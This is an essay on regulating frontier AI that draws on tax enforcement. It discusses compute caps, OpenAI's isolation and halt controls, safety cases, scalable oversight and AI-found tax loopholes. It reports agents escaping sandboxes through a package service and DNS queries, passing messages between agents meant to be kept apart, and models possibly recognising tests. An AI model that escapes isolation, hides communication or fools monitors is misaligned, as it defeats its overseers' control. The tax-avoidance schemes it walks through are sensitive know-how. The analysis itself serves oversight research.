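| Limited access to files and tools | The operator's computer system | Misuse of whatever access the agent needs for its job |
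| No internet connection | Network equipment | Sabotage inside the laboratory, or bad advice that people act on |
| Power to halt | The system that runs the model | Anything done before someone gives the order |

A cap on computing can also become less effective at limiting harm over time. Suppose the computing needed to build an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. Three years after a government sets a cap, a developer could stay within it and still build a model that would have required 27 times the cap when it was set. Inflation similarly erodes a tax threshold set in dollars, but it is slower and governments publish a measure of it. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, and would need to understand progress in training methods to know by how much.

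### OpenAI's isolation and halt

OpenAI has recently tried several of these limits on its own models. In July 2026, models in an internal hacking test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models had been using an internal service for software packages as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate, and the same service gave them a route to the internet. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, the safety document OpenAI published in November 2026.

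OpenAI tightened its controls after the July breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reverses the burden of proof in a small way. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. It had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

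The new controls failed on September 20, when an agent in a training exercise found a gap in the network filter and used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, so employees shut it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers of the network.

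By November, OpenAI had a faster way to stop a model, which it describes in *Control Room*. A model produces output only when a job requests it from the computers running the model. When someone orders a halt, the system marks the job as stopped, and those computers refuse its next request. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the computers briefly store earlier permissions. The halt works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop button into their program. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request.

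Refusing by default is a good design, because an agent that disabled the switch would also stop itself. But 35 seconds is only the last part of the delay. In the September case, the agent would have been online for more than 12 minutes even if it had been halted the instant the alert came. A halt also can't recall data that an agent has already sent or remove a program it has installed on someone else's computer.

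OpenAI could detect the September breach quickly because isolation forbade any outside contact, so staff didn't need to know why the agent was contacting a chatbot or whether it meant any harm. In this respect, isolation works despite an analytic gap. However, it requires engineers to find every route out of their own network before the model does, and they missed one in July and another in September. A network is much easier to understand than a frontier model, but the gap could reappear if models become much better than people at finding a network's weaknesses. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers continually.

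Isolation also covers only the first stage of a model's development and use. OpenAI separates research, internal use and public release, with a required safety review between them. Once its employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. From then on, the company relies more on monitoring, filters and the model's good behaviour. The strictest limit therefore applies when the agent is least useful to customers, since an agent with no outside access can't pay a supplier or book a flight.

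Governments are considering giving themselves the power to halt AI systems. One bill in Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while another would leave that power with the companies. In September, California's governor ordered officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models and to test it regularly, according to Stan. Regular tests matter because the automatic stop failed when OpenAI needed it in September. An inspector could order a halt at a random time and measure how long it takes, without knowing anything about the model. But large models can be hard to halt because they run in many data centres that are built to keep working when parts fail, and the developer may not control all of them.

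### Safety cases

A licence for an advanced model would require its developer to show that the model is safe enough for a stated use. In aviation and nuclear power, companies usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because models behave in complex new ways at each new level of ability, which makes it hard to build safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power.

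A simple case for training a model in isolation might have four steps:

| Step in the argument | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| The training computers have no route to the internet | Inspect the network and try to get data out |
| Monitoring would detect an escape | Stage escapes and count how many it detects |
| Staff can halt the model within 35 seconds | Order surprise halts and time them |
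| The model would not try to escape | No reliable method yet, since the model may recognise a test |

An inspector with ordinary technical training could check most of the first three. The fourth brings back the analytic gap, because the developer would have to explain how the model behaves in untested situations, and officials would have to judge the explanation. AI tools might help them if the tools are trustworthy.

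Even checkable steps can together provide less protection than they seem to, because barriers can fail at the same time. Two reporters that use the same AI model can likewise make the same mistake. In July, a single package service undid both the agents' separation from each other and their separation from the internet. An official should therefore ask what the barriers have in common before counting them as separate protections.

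A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote its safety case, finished the year before, had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as complete with more than 40% of the hazards still open. Aircraft engineers understood the Nimrod far better than anyone understands a frontier model, and an outsider who read the case step by step could have noticed the open hazards.

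It also matters who has to be convinced. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee now oversees these decisions. This is better than no review, but it resembles a taxpayer ruling on its own deductions. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports giving public institutions a stronger role in evaluating models before release.

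A regulator with the power to refuse could license only the uses supported by the steps it can check. A developer that can show its model is isolated, but not that the model will behave well, could train it offline or sell it as an agent with strict limits on access and spending. The developer would need further permission to give the model open access to the internet. Applying this rule to every AI system would ban many useful agents that will never do serious damage, because nobody can yet prove how any of them will behave. The rule makes more sense for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, because the harm would be so much larger than the lost benefit that even a small chance of it justifies a refusal.

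## AI systems as the regulator's analysts

Officials who refuse whatever they can't understand will sometimes block something harmless. If an AI system could analyze what they can't and explain it to them, they would not have to refuse it by default, and the analytic gap might close. A tax agency could use such a system to find loopholes in a law before it passes, choose whom to audit, and judge other people's tax avoidance schemes. So far, AI models have been better at inventing schemes than at judging them.

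### Searching a law before it passes

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would read a draft law, ruling or judgment and look for ways to combine it with existing law to avoid tax.

A 1974 IRS ruling shows why this could help. It held that when a company used its own shares to buy another company's shares, its basis in the shares it received was zero. The ruling looked safe for the government because a low basis normally means more tax later. But another rule taxed American companies when their foreign subsidiaries bought US property, and it measured each purchase by its basis. The accounting firm PwC combined the two so that a foreign subsidiary could put its cash into a US company in exchange for shares, and the taxable purchase would supposedly be valued at zero. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the strategy came to light.

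Searching a draft ruling for avoidance schemes is much easier than searching all existing law. Suppose there are 100,000 statutes, rulings and court decisions, and that a scheme combines two of them. The draft can form 100,000 pairs with existing law, while existing law already contains about 5 billion pairs. So the government has an advantage with new law, but private advisers can more easily afford to search existing law.

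By 2025, Blair-Stanek and colleagues had written up 36 known tax schemes in enough detail to test AI models. Each write-up took a tax lawyer at least nine hours. They gave two models from 2024 the relevant laws, the starting facts and the goal of each scheme, and asked for a way to reach the goal. An expert judged 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview workable, and 7 of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models did not have to find the relevant laws themselves, which is a large part of an adviser's work.

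One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools several investors' money, and two bets, one of which gains whatever the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one bet loses $10 million while the other gains $10 million. The fund closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer reports $9 million of the loss. The other investors then add enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer reports $1 million of the gain. The taxpayer therefore reports a net loss of $8 million, although the two bets together lost nothing.

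Closing both bets in one year avoids Congress's limits on such pairs. A court might still deny the tax benefit for lack of economic substance, but an agency would want to know about the scheme before anyone sold it.

These scores are now out of date. Current models are much better at long chains of reasoning and would probably produce more workable schemes. Researchers have since used language models to find loopholes in German law, which also suggests that the models have improved.

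A law may still have loopholes after a search finds none. Blair-Stanek and colleagues would accept many false alarms to miss fewer schemes, because tax lawyers are good at rejecting schemes that wouldn't work but poor at foreseeing new ones. This makes sense if the agency has enough lawyers to review the alarms.

They also proposed making taxpayers report any strategy that they or their advisers found with AI, unless the tool was available to the public. That exemption was reasonable in 2022, when the main worry was a secret system at a large accounting firm. Now that anyone can subscribe to a very capable model, the exemption would exclude most of the strategies worth reporting. But without it, the reporting duty would cover much ordinary tax advice.

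### Turning tax law into a program

*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) translates a selection of corporate and tax rules into a computer program instead of asking a language model to reason about the text. In the test case, an American company owns a patent and wants to do business in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. It can set up subsidiaries, including in Bermuda, and license or transfer the patent among them. The program tries many sequences of these steps and calculates the after-tax profit for each.

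Every complete structure did the same business in the same countries, so without loopholes their profits should have been about equal, but they fell into distinct groups. Structures in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. A second program then found the pattern that the profitable structures shared, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the other companies. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

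The program rediscovered a famous scheme from a small set of rules that the researchers had chosen with that scheme in mind, so the result is weak evidence that the program could find an unknown one. Its main advantage is that it lists the provisions and shows the calculation behind each result, so an official can check both.

Fratrič and colleagues found that language models were not yet good enough at translating legal rules into code, and called this the main bottleneck. Models have become much better at writing formal code since then. But a computer can't establish that the code means what the statute means, because that is often the question a court would have to decide. A mistranslation could hide a real loophole or create an imaginary one. The researchers address this by letting users add competing interpretations and run them all, which helps when someone has thought of the interpretation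 that matters.

### What the IRS does with AI

The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. These uses include helping to select audits and answer taxpayers' questions. Outsiders can't assess much of this work because 65 of the uses were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt from public reporting as research.

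Machine learning is well suited to choosing whom to audit, because the IRS receives far more tax returns than its staff can read. But a model trained on past audits will tend to miss what the auditors missed, such as offshore accounts.

The goal officials give the model also matters. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not record race. In simulated audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low earners, choosing returns to find the most unpaid tax did not produce this disparity, but choosing them to avoid audits that find nothing tended to. An agency that wants few fruitless audits will pick simple returns that probably contain small errors over complicated ones.

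GAO reported in March 2026 that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools, that the agency had no plan for finding the skills it needed, and that its list of AI uses was incomplete. According to FedScoop, the agency's research unit, one of the heaviest users of AI, spent more than $58 million on the technology in fiscal year 2024 and then lost 63 people who worked on it.

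The inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, found that the IRS did not consistently track how it checks the quality of the data in its high-impact models (Bracken 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). In some cases the agency had not yet assessed the risks of its AI at all (Cohn 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). TIGTA also found that the IRS's data on its chatbots was too unreliable to show whether they worked well (Bramwell 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). Measuring how many schemes a model has missed will be much harder than measuring whether a chatbot has helped a taxpayer. The head of the agency nonetheless wants an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of its smaller workforce (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

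Meanwhile, AI is adding to the agency's work. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* that the IRS and the Treasury are receiving an overwhelming number of public comments, many of them written by AI. The IRS now lists abusive transactions through rules that need public consultation, so anyone who wants to delay a listing can use AI to send thousands of plausible objections at almost no cost. Officials could use AI to group the duplicates and summarise the rest. But courts expect agencies to answer every significant point, so a summary that left out one significant objection could give a court a reason to strike down the rule.

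### Judging someone else's scheme

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also tested models as critics. They changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme clearly failed. In the trust scheme, for example, they gave the foreign investor, instead of the American, the power to take the sub-trust's property, so the loss would never reach the American's tax return. They then asked three reasoning models from 2025 whether each scheme was viable, meaning it had enough legal support that a taxpayer who disclosed it might avoid a penalty. In a separate test, the models graded schemes that other models had invented, and the researchers compared their grades with an expert's.

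| Model | Working schemes it called viable | Broken schemes it called viable | Rank correlation with the expert's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0.30 |

An expert would not have called any of the broken schemes viable. The models invented facts that would make the schemes work, so the researchers reworded the broken steps to rule those facts out. They repeated this until all three models agreed, under a stricter test, that none of the broken schemes was legally correct. The error rates in the table come from the reworded versions and might have been higher with the originals.

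The last column measures how closely a model's ranking of the schemes matched the expert's. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Claude graded half of the schemes higher than the expert did and never gave the lowest grade.

A critic this lenient would not save an agency much work. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate schemes, of which 100 would work. At o3's rates, the critic would pass about 97 of the working schemes and 3,300 of the others, so only about 3% of the schemes that reached the agency's lawyers would work. Real candidates may be easier to reject than schemes with a single altered step, but working ones would probably also be rarer than one in a hundred.

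Current models would very likely do better, though it isn't clear that they have lost the tendency to agree. The model in the SocioHack experiment flagged only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative, but that model was small. Repeating the test with broken schemes that no model has seen would show whether current models still tend to agree. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have kept 31 of the 36 schemes unpublished, partly for this purpose, and shared the full set with IRS researchers.

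### When checking is easier than inventing

An AI analyst less capable than the avoider's AI could still be useful if checking a scheme takes less ability than inventing it. Formal proofs in mathematics are easier to check than to find, because a computer can check them line by line. People only have to make sure that the statement proved is the one they care about.

Some parts of a tax scheme can be checked almost as easily. In the trust scheme, an official would have to settle claims of very different kinds:

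| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| A $100 million basis and a $20 million sale make an $80 million loss | Arithmetic |
| The taxpayer paid $20 million and received the certificates | Bank and trust records |
| If the trust keeps the old basis, the loss goes on the taxpayer's return | The trust rules, perhaps in a formal model |
| The taxpayer did not simply buy the asset | A judge |
| The law was not meant to allow this deduction | A judge |

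An AI analyst could help officials a great deal by splitting a scheme into claims like these, because they would then know where to spend their time. But no program can check the last two claims, and an analyst that gets them wrong may still argue persuasively.

The test results fit this pattern. When a model graded how closely a proposed step matched the known answer, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a human expert's. When models judged a whole scheme without an answer to compare it with, the correlation was 0.30 to 0.48.

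Many AI agents' plans would be even harder to check. If an agent recommends buying a supplier, it may take years to see whether the purchase was a good idea, and even then nobody will know what would have happened without it.

### Oversight across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen model gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game between two AI models and rated the players with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. In chess, a player who is d points weaker than the opponent has an expected score of

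1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

which is about 9% at a gap of 400 points.

The researchers tested oversight in four games. In one, a model tried to hide a security flaw in computer code while another looked for it. The others were a debate, a war game and Mafia, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest. The researchers then estimated the best results from a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the war game. Success rates fell in all four games as the gap grew.

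A simplified version shows why a chain helps only up to a point. Suppose checking is easier than hiding, which gives each overseer a 400-point bonus. One overseer facing a gap of 400 points then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each step is more reliable, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Without the bonus, one overseer succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two only 6%, so chains are useful only where checking is easier than hiding.

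These figures rely on games with clear winners and on extrapolations from older models, so they are not reliable estimates of the chance of catching a real AI agent. The differences between games are probably more informative, and they suggest that an overseer's chances depend heavily on the task.

Debate did best, and other researchers have tested it too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) also found that debate helped model judges that lacked a text the debaters had. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics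 and logic problems. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after a debate between two models than after advice from one.

In tax enforcement terms, debate clearly helps with an information gap and may or may not help with an analytic one. An agency could have one model defend a scheme and another attack it, as lawyers do in court. This would be most useful if the attacking model could point to a document or calculation that officials can check themselves.

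### Renting an analyst from the regulated company

The strongest AI models belong to the companies that an AI regulator oversees, a problem the IRS does not have. Using a developer's model to investigate that developer would be like the IRS hiring KPMG to review the structure that KPMG had sold to Microsoft. The developer might learn from the regulator's questions what the regulator was investigating, and could change or withdraw the model. The model might also judge the developer's conduct leniently, even if nobody intended it, because the developer chose what the model learned to approve of.

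The regulator's analyst may be a copy of the model it is examining. If a flaw in training led the agent to consider its own plan acceptable, the copy is likely to agree. The regulator could instead use a rival developer's model, or run a model with published weights on its own computers. Running the model itself keeps the regulator's questions private, but the best models with published weights are some months behind the leading ones, which widens the gap in ability that the regulator was trying to close.

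Public purchasing adds another delay. The IRS office that handles contracts for AI tools lost 40% of its staff in spring 2025, and the agency's chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half of the team left, according to The Washington Times (2026). A company can start using a new model the day it comes out, but an agency that needs a year to buy one will always be analyzing new schemes with a year-old model.

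Legislators could remove much of this delay by requiring developers to give the regulator each new model before release, to run on government computers. To test for favouritism, the regulator could give the model pairs of case files that differ only in the company's name and compare its answers, although a model that detected the test might answer more fairly than usual.

Hadfield points out that an outsider who can only send a model questions can't tell how often users ask similar questions, what filters the developer has added, or whether the developer has changed the model since the outsider tested it. An AI analyst with the same limited access would be no better informed.

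### Automated compliance

AI can also reduce the cost of obeying the rules. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI agents to take over many of the tasks that AI laws require, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, watching for security incidents and filing reports. They expect some costs to remain, because some tests need people and better software can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before release.

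Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a law into force only once AI can do most of the work of complying. Their example is a ban on exporting, without permission, any model that would make it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. The ban would take effect once an official had certified a tool that recognises such models, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each and a price of at most $10,000 per test. Small companies could then afford to comply, and tool developers would know they had a market.

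O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the danger could arrive before the tool. Certifying the tool would also be difficult. To show that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would need a large set of models already known to be dangerous, and there may be only a few. A tool that misses 5% would still have about a 60% chance of catching all ten dangerous models in a test.

They also suggest treating companies that properly use an approved tool more leniently, for example by inspecting them less often or presuming they have complied. A company would lose this protection if it gave the tool misleading information. This arrangement resembles an advance ruling in tax, and they can imagine a regulator's AI giving such guidance almost instantly. Business information in a request could stay hidden from human officials unless a dispute arose.

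Instant rulings would help honest companies, which now wait months for an answer or go without one. But they would also make loopholes easier to find. An AI agent could submit 10,000 versions of a plan and use the most aggressive one that passed. If officials couldn't read the requests, they wouldn't notice. A regulator could reduce this risk by limiting the number of requests, keeping a record of them, and having a person examine any company that submits many small variations of one plan.

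Cheaper compliance mostly helps with information and capacity. A regulator could reasonably demand fuller records and more frequent tests if they cost companies little, but someone would still have to judge what the results meant.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose getting that judgement from a new industry of private regulators. The government would set the results it wanted, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars below that of human drivers. It would license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one and follow its technical rules. A private regulator whose methods failed to deliver the results would lose its licence.

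The closest existing example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency. But it has no competitors, and competition is central to Hadfield's proposal. She expects competition to attract investment and specialists that a government department could not afford, and to produce better tools for testing AI, some of which would be AI systems themselves. The government would need less technical skill, because it would only have to judge whether the private regulators got results.

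Companies might hire whichever private regulator asked the least of them. Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to please their customers, but argues that the threat of losing all their business would restrain them. She thinks industry would probably be no more likely to capture them than to capture public officials, who have tight budgets and may hope for jobs in the industry.

Her argument is convincing for harms that are common and easy to count. If cars approved by one private regulator crash twice as often as those approved by another, officials will know within months. The argument is much weaker for rare disasters. A private regulator that approved dangerous models could go years without an accident, win customers with low prices and look just like a careful one. Officials could still compare private regulators before anything went wrong by sending each of them models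 with planted faults. They could then suspend the licences of those that kept missing the faults.
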